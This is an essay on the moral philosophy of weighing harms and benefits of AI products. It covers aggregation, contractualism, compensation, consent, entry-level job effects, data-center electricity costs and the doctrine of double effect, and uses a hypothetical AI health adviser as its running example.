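A total of lives or life-years saved doesn't show who gains and who loses. The health adviser prevents 900 deaths a year among its 10 million users and causes 300. If both effects are spread evenly, each user's risk of dying falls by 6 in 100,000 a year. Now suppose all 300 deaths occur among 1 million users who gain nothing, perhaps because they have a chronic illness whose warning signs the adviser misreads. Their risk rises by 30 in 100,000, while the risk for the other 9 million falls by 10 in 100,000. The adviser saves a net 600 lives in both cases.

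One reason to look for these people is that the company may be able to protect them and still release the adviser. If it could recognise all 1 million and send them to a doctor instead, the adviser would prevent 900 deaths and cause none. An imperfect check would also help. If it caught 80% of the people at risk and wrongly turned away 10% of everyone else, the adviser would prevent 810 deaths and cause 60, for a net gain of 750. But sometimes a developer knows who will be harmed but can't exclude them, for example because a public health service has to offer everyone the same adviser. The company then has to decide whether a gain to 9 million people justifies a loss to 1 million others.

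### The separateness of persons

People often accept a small harm now to avoid a larger one later, as when they go to the dentist. The best-known objection to treating a whole society this way comes from *A Theory of Justice*, by the philosopher John Rawls. He argues that utilitarians extend one person's principle of choice to everyone by "conflating all persons into one" (quoted in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a page on a website about utilitarianism). The dentist's patient gets both the pain and the healthy teeth, but in the uneven version of the health adviser, 1 million people get the danger and 9 million others get the protection.

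The blog post *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes the utilitarian R. M. Hare's reply that equal concern for people just means giving equal weight to their interests. On his view, adding up interests doesn't ignore anyone. Hare is right about that, but Rawls's complaint is about what happens after everyone has been counted. The 300 people who die get nothing in return from the 900 who live, however carefully the company weighed everyone's interests.

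T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* offers an alternative to adding up harms across people. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing one person's objection with another's, without combining many small objections into a large one. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's main example. Heavy equipment has fallen on a man's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. He is getting extremely painful shocks, and nobody can free him without cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Many people are watching a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the station waits until the match ends.

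Scanlon thinks the station should immediately free the man being shocked, however many people are watching. For someone who adds up everyone's harms, the answer depends on the size of the audience. If an hour of shocks is as bad as 10 million people each missing fifteen minutes of football, then on this view the station should wait whenever more than 10 million people are watching. Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's conviction, but his only evidence is a joke about Harvard philosophers.

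### The costs of refusing to add

Governments routinely trade small benefits against rare deaths. Lowering every speed limit to 20 kilometres an hour would save many lives, but almost nobody wants it because millions of journeys would take longer. Drivers mostly share both the danger and the convenience, so each might accept the trade for herself. The example is therefore weaker support than it seems for adding up benefits and harms across different people.

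Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, has a more precise argument that people who accept small risks are already committed to adding. It has two premises:

- It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.

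It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Denying the first premise means preferring five expected deaths (5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) to one. Denying the second seems to rule out driving to a shop for painkillers if the drive carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Both denials are hard to accept, though the first is easier for someone who thinks that a tiny risk gives nobody much to complain about.

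In *Comparing harms*, Norcross (1997) defended killing an innocent person to stop a vast number of headaches, if the world without the headaches is at least as good. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption, and that his analogy for making the conclusion easier to accept is dubious. Arguments for adding up harms across people often claim that a death is less bad than many lost legs, a lost leg is less bad than many broken ones, and so on down to headaches. Such a chain can fail to reach headaches if its steps keep shrinking. For example, if a death has a severity of 100, a headache has a severity of 1, and each step goes halfway to 50, the severities will be 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, never falling below 50.

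Someone who never adds up harms across people also has trouble explaining why a lifeboat should go to five drowning people rather than one, since each of the six has the same objection to being left. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that numbers should count in some trade-offs but not others, so that many lives can outweigh one life but many headaches can't. On a common version of this view, a smaller harm counts only if it is serious enough compared with the largest harm at stake.

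This compromise runs into difficulty when there are more than two groups. Suppose a rescuer can save one person from dying, 1,000 people from each losing a hand, or a million people from each breaking a wrist. Losing a hand is relevant to a death, and breaking a wrist is relevant to losing a hand, but breaking a wrist is not relevant to a death. The 1,000 hands then outweigh the life, the million wrists outweigh the hands, and the life outweighs the wrists. The rescuer faces the same kind of loop as the committee choosing between three drugs. In a thesis on Scanlon's theory, Van Gils concludes that every version of the relevance view works only with two groups of claimants.

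For the health adviser, limited adding would mean that 900 deaths can outweigh 300, but that no amount of worry over harmless symptoms can count against saving lives. The company would then have no use for the break-even weight of 12%. This is a serious drawback, because the product might worry a hundred million people to save one life.

### Judging risks before or after the event

Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. On the ex ante view, they compare each person's prospects before anyone knows who will come to harm. On the ex post view, they compare what will happen to people, even if nobody yet knows who they are.

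In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with a choice between three vaccines for a million children who face a deadly virus. Vaccine 1 saves all of them but leaves each with a lesser permanent injury. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

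Vaccines 2 and 3 each lead to about 1,000 deaths. On the ex ante view, Vaccine 2 may still be acceptable, because each child might reasonably prefer a tiny risk of death to a certain injury; Vaccine 3 is not, because the 1,000 identified children gain nothing from it. On the ex post view, both are wrong, because the children who die have a stronger objection than any injured child. A consequentialist who adds up harms across people also treats the two alike, but prefers both to Vaccine 1 if the injury is worse than a thousandth of a death.

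On the ex ante view, whether an act is wrong can depend awkwardly on what the decision-maker knows. If a genetic test identified the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 2 would fail, using the vaccine would become wrong, though the same children would die. A developer could exploit this by never checking which users its product harms. The foreseeable-outcome standard prevents this, as it does for a company that runs no tests.

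Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging ex post. But the ex post view seems to prohibit many valuable activities, a problem that *The Luckless and the Doomed* acknowledges while defending the view. For example, building a bridge will probably kill someone, and no individual's shorter drive to work is as important as that person's life.

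If the deaths caused by the health adviser are spread evenly, every user's risk drops, so nobody has an ex ante objection to release. If they all fall on 1 million users, each of those users can object to an extra risk of 30 in 100,000, while each of the others can object only to losing a risk reduction of 10 in 100,000. The ex ante view therefore forbids release in that case. Ex post, each of the 300 people who would die because of the adviser has as strong an objection to releasing it as each of the 900 who would die without it has to withholding it. If numbers can break ties, the ex post view favors release in both cases.

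The tests give the opposite results for a product that offers only convenience. Suppose a different adviser prevents no deaths and causes 300 a year, with the risk spread evenly over 10 million users, and saves each user some trips to the doctor. If a life is valued at $10 million, each user's 3 in 100,000 risk of death costs $300 a year.

| Product | Adding | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
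| Health adviser, deaths spread evenly | Release | Release | Release |
| Health adviser, deaths among 1 million users | Release | Don't release | Release |
| Convenience worth $500 a year to each user, deaths spread evenly | Release | Release | Don't release |

A consequentialist doesn't have to adopt either test. But a developer should find out which row its product is in, because it can't tell the first row from the second by looking at average risk.

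### Possible and actual compensation

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. When the health adviser lowers every user's risk, releasing it is a Pareto improvement in users' prospects, but not in their final outcomes, because 300 of them die. The weaker Kaldor–Hicks test, named after economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

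The uneven health adviser passes this test. If a life is valued at $10 million, each of the 9 million winners gains $1,000 a year and each of the 1 million losers loses $3,000. If each winner paid $400, the total of $3.6 billion would be enough to give each loser $3,600, leaving both winners and losers $600 better off. Without the payments, each loser is still $3,000 worse off, even though the winners could have compensated them.

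Compensation that nobody pays therefore shouldn't count as a benefit, though a consequentialist can still approve of the release because its total is higher even without it. If the company measures the losers' loss by what they would pay to avoid it, the compensation test is also easier to pass when the losers are poor.

Some economists defend the test as a long-run policy. They argue that if governments and companies keep choosing the larger gain, people who lose from one decision will gain from another, and nearly everyone will end up ahead. This works when different people lose each time, but AI systems often do badly for people missing from the training data, and the same people may be missing from the next system's data too.

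The company also has to choose whom to pay. For $3 billion, it could pay $3,000 to each of the 1 million people at risk or $10 million to each of the 300 bereaved families. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the eventual victims should get anything. If the risk was a good bet for someone in advance, she seems to have no complaint when she loses. A consequentialist can more easily justify paying the families, because the money helps them and gives the company a reason to make the adviser safer. If each death costs the company $10 million, cutting yearly deaths from 300 to 100 saves it $2 billion a year.

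### Giving priority to people who are worse off

A consequentialist who worries about unequal losses can change how she values outcomes. Under priority weighting, a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone whose life is going worse. The weighting applies to welfare itself, after any conversion from money, so it is separate from the point that $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

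One way to do this is to add the square roots of people's lifetime welfare, measured in good years of life. Suppose the 300 people the adviser kills die at 25, when they would otherwise have died of an illness at 49, and the 900 people it saves live to 90 instead of 81.

| | 900 people saved | 300 people killed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, simply added | +8,100 | −7,200 | +900 |
| Square roots, added | 900 × (√90 − √81) ≈ +438 | 300 × (√25 − √49) = −600 | −162 |

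The adviser does more good than harm on the simple sum, but the weighted sum reverses this result. With a milder weighting, which raises each lifetime to the power 0.9, the good slightly exceeds the harm again. The idea of priority doesn't determine how strong the weighting should be, so a company that uses a weighting should report the result for several strengths.

Priority weighting only partly meets Rawls's objection, because the company still adds gains and losses across people. It also doesn't penalise concentrated risk as such. If the 1 million users are as well off as everyone else, 300 deaths among them count the same as 300 deaths spread over all 10 million. Someone who thinks the concentration is unfair in itself must either count fairness as part of what makes an outcome good or stop judging by outcomes alone.

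### Consent to risk

A person can object to a risk even if it is good for her on average and comes with full compensation, because nobody asked her before imposing it. This objection is separate from the one about unfair distribution, so it would apply even to the even version of the health adviser if a government made everyone use it.

Users can consent by choosing the product if they know what they are choosing. Someone in the high-risk million who reads that the adviser lowers the average user's risk by 6 in 100,000 hasn't agreed to a rise of 30 in 100,000 in their own risk. Some people never get a choice, such as patients who can't see a doctor because worried users have taken the appointments. Requiring all of them to agree would amount to a ban, as Haggstrom said of superintelligence.

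Consequentialists value consent mainly for its results. People know things about themselves that the company doesn't, and a clear warning lets them act on that knowledge. If two-thirds of the high-risk group stopped using the adviser after a warning, yearly deaths would fall from 300 to about 100. People who think consent matters in itself would consider the warning necessary even if it saved nobody.

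### Entry-level jobs

Young people looking for their first job may be bearing a large share of the harm from AI at work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers and finds no job losses across the whole economy. But in the occupations where AI can do most of the work, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in June 2026 was about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

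Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The 19% figure is the relative gap between the two groups (89/110 is 19% below 1), not the share of young workers who lost a job. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people. Where workers used AI to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced people. A developer who looked only at total employment would miss these effects.

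It is much less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) finds a similar pattern in government records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Tucker thinks monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

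Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation, because new employees learn less when their colleagues are at home. WQCS's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) reports a New York Fed study that attributes nearly two-thirds of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. That study ends in 2024, before the most capable AI systems arrived. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, up to 2025. Separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points each in the junior share of new hires. In a model that included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

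Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their gap remains after they control for remote work, so the studies conflict, though they measure different outcomes. Separating the two causes is hard because the same office jobs are exposed to both. The correlation between the two exposures is 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in new graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. There could still be fewer entry-level office jobs, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is not unemployed.

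For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 21 fewer in June 2026 than expected from the comparison. If AI caused a third of the shortfall, it accounts for about 7 of those 21. A developer could reasonably try values from near 0 to 21 and see whether the decision changes. The remedy also depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think better management of remote staff could fix much of the problem if remote work is responsible, but that more drastic policies would be needed if AI is.

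Priority weighting may not favour these graduates, since many of them will earn more than average over their lives. Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, notes that employment rates since December 2019 have fallen slightly more for young people without degrees, who are less likely to do jobs exposed to AI. A fund for people who are worse off might help those without degrees first, whatever caused their difficulties.

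### Electricity and the neighbours of data centers

People who never use AI can still pay for it through their electricity bills. PJM, the largest regional grid in the United States, runs from the Midwest to the mid-Atlantic. It holds auctions in which power plants sell capacity, a promise to be available in later years. When supply is tight, extra demand raises the price for every buyer.

Suppose households and other existing customers buy 100 units at $100 each, and data centers then buy 5 more, which raises the price of every unit to $150. The data centers pay $750, about 5% of the new total of $15,750. The existing customers pay $5,000 more than before for the same 100 units. A buyer can therefore account for a small share of the total bill and still greatly increase what everyone else pays.

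PJM's independent market monitor attributed 9% of wholesale costs in the year up to August to data centers, according to Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026). Total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion. Data centers accounted for a larger share of capacity charges, nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions, according to Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The monitor also blamed them directly for a rise in the wholesale price from $77.78 to $136.53 per megawatt-hour between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026) reports. Household bills have risen less, by 14% over the past few years according to the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, in Broadband Breakfast's *Data Centers Are Increasing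 Consumer Energy Costs In Mid-Atlantic, Say Panelists* (2026).

In the example, the customers' extra $5,000 goes to the owners of existing power plants. The loss and gain cancel out in dollars, but not in welfare. With log utility, paying an extra $250 a year reduces the welfare of a household living on $25,000 about ten times as much as that of a household living on $250,000, and most owners of power plants are probably closer to the richer household.

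The technology companies could compensate these customers, and in March 2026 some pledged at the White House to cover their own costs. Tom's Hardware points out that the pledge can't stop the grid from passing costs on to households unless Congress changes the law. The monitor wants data centers to buy directly from power producers, which would keep their demand out of the general auction. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. Until the companies cover the cost, a developer should count the higher bills as a harm of the extra computing its product needs.

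A data center's noise, water use and exhaust from backup generators affect far fewer people than higher electricity prices do, and those people live close to the site. Their town council can refuse permission for the data center or bargain for quieter fans and more tax revenue. A household 300 miles away on the same grid pays the higher price but has no say in the town's decision.

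## Asking whether the harm is a means or a side effect

A household near a new data center may pay more for electricity, but that harm is a side effect, because the data center would run just as well if the bill stayed the same. Other harms are part of how a product works. Software that frightens debtors into paying, for example, works only if the debtors are afraid. Many people think a developer needs a better justification for a harm that its plan relies on than for a side effect.

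Developers who defend a harmful product tend to treat three questions as one: whether the aim is good, whether the means are acceptable, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The answers can differ. A hospital might use the debt software to fund cancer treatment, and the treatment might do more good than the fear does harm, but someone could still object to terrifying people for money.

A consequentialist judges a release by its balance of benefit and harm. Suppose two companies release identical health advisers, one to save lives and the other to make money. Each adviser saves a net 600 lives a year, so the two releases are equally good. A company's aim matters only as evidence about what will happen next. A company that wants only money might skip the year of work that would cut the deaths its adviser causes from 300 to 100. A company that sincerely wants to save lives can also be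 dangerous, because people who are sure they are doing good may not look for harm.

Consequentialists can give intentions a little weight. McMahan (2009) points out in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that many of them would count the absence of any intent to harm as part of a good outcome. But this is then only one value to add to the others, and it would have to be improbably large to matter as much as hundreds of lives.

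### The doctrine of double effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, the means matter separately from the balance. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that he intends to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949. An action that has both a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

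1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Under the doctrine, the first pilot may be acting permissibly, but the second is not. In the Catholic tradition, the ban on killing innocent people as a means is absolute. A secular version can be weaker, requiring only a stronger justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect.

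The doctrine never excuses a side effect merely because nobody intended it. A doctor can't treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she wants only to relieve the pain. If the health adviser prevented 900 deaths and caused 1,300 by mistake, it could meet the first three conditions but would fail the fourth.

People who cause harm as a side effect must also try to reduce it. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that they must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to do so. The laws of war likewise require armies to take all feasible precautions and to warn civilians of an attack when circumstances permit. The health adviser's company therefore has a poor defence in calling the deaths a side effect if it could have recognised the users most at risk and sent them to a doctor.

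A consequentialist can accept most of this, because she already compares benefits with harms and looks for less harmful options. She rejects the second and third conditions as separate requirements. Some critics who aren't consequentialists think that the fourth condition is too vague to be useful, and that more specific principles actually determine whether an act is permissible. The complaint is fair, because the doctrine doesn't specify how many lives the adviser must save to justify 300 deaths. A company that relies on it still has to weigh the benefits against the harms.

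Applying the third condition requires telling a means from a side effect. The philosopher Alan Donagan proposed a counterfactual test for this, which Sharifzadeh (2022) discusses in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics*. If the plan would still bring about the good effect even if the harm somehow didn't occur, the harm is not a means to it. If every civilian miraculously survived, the first pilot's plan would still succeed, but the second pilot's would fail.

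### Two versions of the health adviser

In the version discussed so far, the 300 deaths come from errors. If those people survived, the other 900 would be no worse off and the company would be glad, so the deaths count as a side effect under Donagan's test.

Now suppose the company has an adviser that recognises serious illness but cannot reliably tell which cases are urgent. The company secretly withholds correct warnings from some users, waits for 300 of them to die, and learns from those deaths how to prevent 900 others a year. The deaths are a means, because without them the company would have nothing to learn from and would save nobody.

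| | Errors | Withheld warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 900 | 900 |
| Deaths caused per year | 300 | 300 |
| Would the plan work if the 300 survived? | Yes | No |
| Doctrine of double effect | Permissible if the reason is serious enough and the company minimises the harm | Wrong |
| Net lives saved per year | 600 | 600 |

A consequentialist who counts only this year's deaths has to call the two versions equally good, which most people find very hard to accept. But in the second version, the company also deceives people who rely on it for warnings, which might make the plan wrong under the first condition, whether or not it fails the third. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the distinction between means and side effects is what matters.

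According to Moschella, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff objects that the paired cases in the doctrine's standard examples differ in more than the person's intent, and that the intuitive difference between them disappears once everything else is the same.

### When a harm is very close to the means

The company might reply that it needed only records of how an untreated illness develops, not anyone's death. If every patient had miraculously recovered on the last day, the records would have been just as useful. On this description, withholding the warnings passes Donagan's test, and the 300 deaths count as a side effect.

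Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In an example Sharifzadeh takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave with a group of explorers trapped behind him. They can blow him up or open another way out by moving a rock that will crush him. Anscombe thought it absurd for them to say they intended only to move the rock. In her view, a harm counts as intended if it follows an action immediately and almost certainly.

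Her answer makes the doctrine too strict. It would rule out removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, which defenders of the doctrine usually allow even though the operation kills the fetus. Joseph Boyle defines intention more narrowly, as what the person's plan includes. His critics say this is too permissive, since someone could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people and claim to need only his bulk, not his death.

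Warren Quinn avoided the problem by changing the test. He asked whether the person deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether this contributes to their harm. He called harming people in this way direct agency. The company that withholds warnings uses the 300 patients as a source of data, so it harms them directly, whether or not it needed them to die. When the ordinary adviser makes a mistake, the company gains nothing from the victim's involvement.

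Quinn thought direct harm could be justified, but only by a greater benefit than indirect harm requires. Suppose we count each direct death as *k* deaths. Withholding the warnings is then acceptable if 900 > 300 × *k*, so *k* must be below 3. Quinn's distinction doesn't determine *k*, so someone who thinks using people makes a death twice as bad would accept the plan, while someone who thinks it makes a death five times as bad would reject it.

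Quinn's distinction also covers too much. A surgeon deliberately involves her patient in an operation that may kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as harmful direct agency, but justified, so something other than Quinn's distinction has to explain why it is permissible. Obvious candidates are that the patient consented and that the operation is for his benefit, but neither applies to the people who got no warning.

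Computer scientists have run into similar difficulties turning the doctrine into a program. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) describes a program that checks whether one effect is a means to another by deleting every statement about the people and things involved in the first. If the second effect no longer follows, the first is a means to it. The researchers tested this on a runaway trolley heading for two people. The program allowed flipping a switch to divert the trolley towards a third person, since the two would be safe even if he had never existed. It rejected pushing him into the trolley's path, because without him nothing would stop the trolley.

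This test removes the victim, whereas Donagan's removes only the harm, so it gives the intuitive answer about the man on the track, much as Quinn's distinction does. But removing a person also removes everything else he contributed. If the 300 victims of the ordinary adviser's errors had supplied some of the medical records needed to build it, removing them would ruin the adviser, and the program would wrongly classify their deaths as a means. The researchers acknowledge that their definition works badly when the two effects have objects in common. Their method also can't yet handle uncertainty, so it is of little use for a forecast of 300 deaths among 10 million people.

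### Classifying real harms

Donagan's test and Quinn's distinction disagree about several harms that AI companies actually cause.

| Harm | Would the plan work without the harm? | Does the plan use the people harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Distress of workers who label graphic material | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of privacy when a company collects faces without consent | No, if the collection is itself the harm | Yes |
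| Deaths of pedestrians in road tests of self-driving cars | Yes | Yes, if their behaviour supplies data |
| Hardship of workers whom software replaces | Yes | Usually not |
| Fraud by someone who misuses the product | Yes | No |

The first three come from Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They criticize technical research for habitually treating side effects as accidents that surprise a well-meaning designer. Companies often know about these harms in advance and impose them on people with little power to object.

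Workers who label violent or sexual material are often poorly paid and poorly trained. The company needs them to look at the material but not to suffer, and they would probably label it better if they were calm. Their distress is a side effect under Donagan's test but a direct harm under Quinn's. Under both tests, the company has a reason to blur images, shorten shifts and pay for counselling. The tests differ on how much benefit the finished product must bring to justify any distress that remains.

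For personal data, whether the harm is a means or a side effect depends on what the harm is. Developers of facial recognition use millions of faces to train and test their systems. If using someone's face without permission is itself a harm, it is a means, because the plan can't work without using the faces that way. If the harm is that a stalker later uses the finished system to find that person, it is a side effect, because the developer didn't need it to happen. Netflix is an intermediate case. A class action accused it of exposing subscribers' private viewing records through a competition to improve its film recommendations. The competition needed the records, but it would have worked just as well if nobody could tell whose they were.

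Raji and Dobbe describe tests of self-driving cars as inherently dangerous to pedestrians and other drivers. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber didn't need anyone to die, but a company that wants to teach a car about pedestrians needs some on the street, whereas an ordinary driver would be happy with an empty one. To that extent, Uber was using the pedestrians, most of whom had no idea they were part of a test.

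In this case, whether the death was a means or a side effect matters less than whether Uber tried to reduce the danger. The car's human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior, but federal investigators found that they rarely did, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Even if the death was purely a side effect, the doctrine wouldn't excuse Uber, because the company had not done enough to prevent it.

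Lost jobs can be hard to classify. A firm that buys software to replace its clerks saves money by no longer paying them, so removing them is a means to its goal. Their hardship is a side effect, since the firm would save just as much if they all found better jobs the next day. But if the developer trained the software on recordings of the clerks at work, it did use them, and Quinn's distinction might apply after all. When software instead makes experienced staff more productive and their employer later hires fewer graduates, the graduates' loss is a side effect for the developer on either view.

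For a consequentialist, a harm is equally bad whether it is a means or a side effect. A clerk who loses her home after being dismissed is as badly off whether or not her dismissal was part of a plan. The distinction can still help predict how a developer will behave. A company loses little by protecting its data labellers from distress, which is a side effect of their work, but it will resist a rule against collecting images of faces without consent if its product depends on those images.

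### Misuse by other people

When a criminal misuses a product, the harm results from his own free choice. Suppose drug dealers use the health adviser to learn which symptoms to fake to get strong painkillers, and 20 of their customers die each year. Many people would say the dealers killed those customers and the company only made the deaths possible.

A consequentialist can agree that the dealers deserve most of the blame and still count all 20 deaths, which reduce the net benefit from 600 lives a year to 580. A death is no less bad because a dealer's choice contributed to it. That choice does matter for the forecast, because a dealer, unlike a statistical error, might be deterred by the police. Dealers also adapt, so a safeguard that would have stopped 15 deaths last year may stop only 5 next year.

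The company might consider no longer telling users which symptoms led to its advice. If this prevented 5 deaths from misuse but caused 40 honest users to die because they ignored advice they didn't understand, it would be a mistake. The company should look for a less harmful safeguard, such as limiting how many sets of symptoms one person can try in a day.

Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that developers are morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of their systems, even unintended ones. They illustrate the limit of this responsibility with an imaginary machine that kills a random person whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. You aren't to blame for the death if you have no idea the machine exists, but if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it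 will land.

Trusilo and Danks are mainly concerned with the use of civilian AI in war. In one of their cases, Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, although nothing suggests that EleutherAI designed the model for fighting. They think developers should expect such uses because AI is so adaptable, but can reduce their responsibility by taking precautions. They recommend testing a system's capabilities from several perspectives, hiding watermarks in a model's weights, and monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts.

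An obvious objection is that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer when someone uses a hammer as a weapon. Trusilo and Danks reply that AI is different because it can improve almost every other technology, including weapons. This is a good reason to expect more harm from AI than from hammers, but it doesn't make the harm more foreseeable, since anyone can foresee that some hammers will be used as weapons. The two cases differ instead in how much harm the product adds and how easily its maker could prevent it.

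The prediction that someone will use a system in a war is too general to guide a developer, because it applies to nearly every AI system, even a spelling checker. A developer needs to ask which uses are likely, how much worse the product makes them, and what each precaution would achieve. A hidden mark in a model may help investigators trace it after an attack, but it prevents harm only if the risk of being caught deters someone. A consequentialist would credit the developer only for the harm that a precaution prevents.

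### Whether intentions can make an act wrong

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it absurd to make an act's permissibility depend on the intentions behind it. In an example of hers that McMahan quotes, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military site next to a children's hospital. The bombing would have the same effects whether he wanted to destroy the site or to terrorise the enemy by killing the children. Under the doctrine of double effect, we would have to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson wrote. She thought he should consider the facts about the bombing rather than examine his own intentions.

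T. M. Scanlon develops this objection in the first part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He thinks people confuse what someone may do with how well she made her decision. Thomson's example is a doctor who gives a dying patient the only drug that will relieve his pain, knowing that it will kill him and relishing the thought. The doctor has a serious moral fault, but the patient wants the drug and shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

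Scanlon still has to explain why it seems so wrong to use a death as a means. In one of his cases, a hospital has enough medicine to cure either five patients or one, and may give it to the five. In another, five patients need organs, and the hospital lets a sixth die by withholding medicine that nobody else needs. Scanlon argues that the difference depends on the duty to give someone medicine, not on the doctors' intentions. That duty has an exception when five others need the same doses, but no exception for when the patient's organs would be useful.

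This explanation fits the withheld warnings well. The company has a duty to warn users it knows to be ill, and wanting data does not excuse it from that duty. We can conclude this without knowing what its managers intended.

A purer test of intention would be a case in which a company releases the ordinary adviser while one director secretly hopes for the 300 deaths because he wants the data. It would be odd to withhold the adviser because of him and let the other 900 people die. But he should have no say over repairs, since he has a reason to leave the errors in.

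*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* uses a similar case to support a different conclusion. Two self-driving cars must each hit either a dog or a person, and one of them has learned to like killing dogs. If both hit the dog, the paper's program approves only the car without that preference. The paper concludes that a program needs access to a system's intentions to check whether the system follows the doctrine. Thomson's objection seems stronger here, because both cars ought to hit the dog. The reason to repair the car that likes killing dogs is that it will go on to hit other dogs when it doesn't have to.

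McMahan replies to Thomson that the doctrine's defenders don't expect people to decide what to do by inspecting their own minds. A pilot who already plans to terrorise the enemy can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and the answer is no. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of intention, and restates the doctrine by distinguishing types of act from particular acts.

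McMahan adds that many of the critics can't consistently dismiss intention as merely a fact about the agent. Suppose an enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and you could save him only by breaking several of your own bones. You may let him die, but it seems that you may not shoot him yourself to keep his organs fit for transplant, even though he would die at the same time either way. The victim is no worse off if you shoot him, so Thomson and others who think killing is worse than letting die are also relying on a fact about the agent. This is a good reply to them, but not to a consequentialist, who doesn't think that killing is worse in itself.

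Intentions are even harder to identify in a company, because nine directors may vote for a launch for nine different reasons. It is much more practical for outsiders to read the plan and ask whether it would still work if nobody were harmed. Using this test concedes a good deal to Thomson, because it examines what the company would do rather than why the directors want to do it.

### What people make of "we did not intend it"

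Many people won't believe a company that says it never intended the harm its products cause, at least if the company knew about the harm and didn't care. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company chairman approves a profitable new program, saying that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much money as possible. In one story he has heard that the program will harm the environment, and in the other that it will help.

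Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military version with 42 people, in which a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into enemy fire, 77% said he had done so intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

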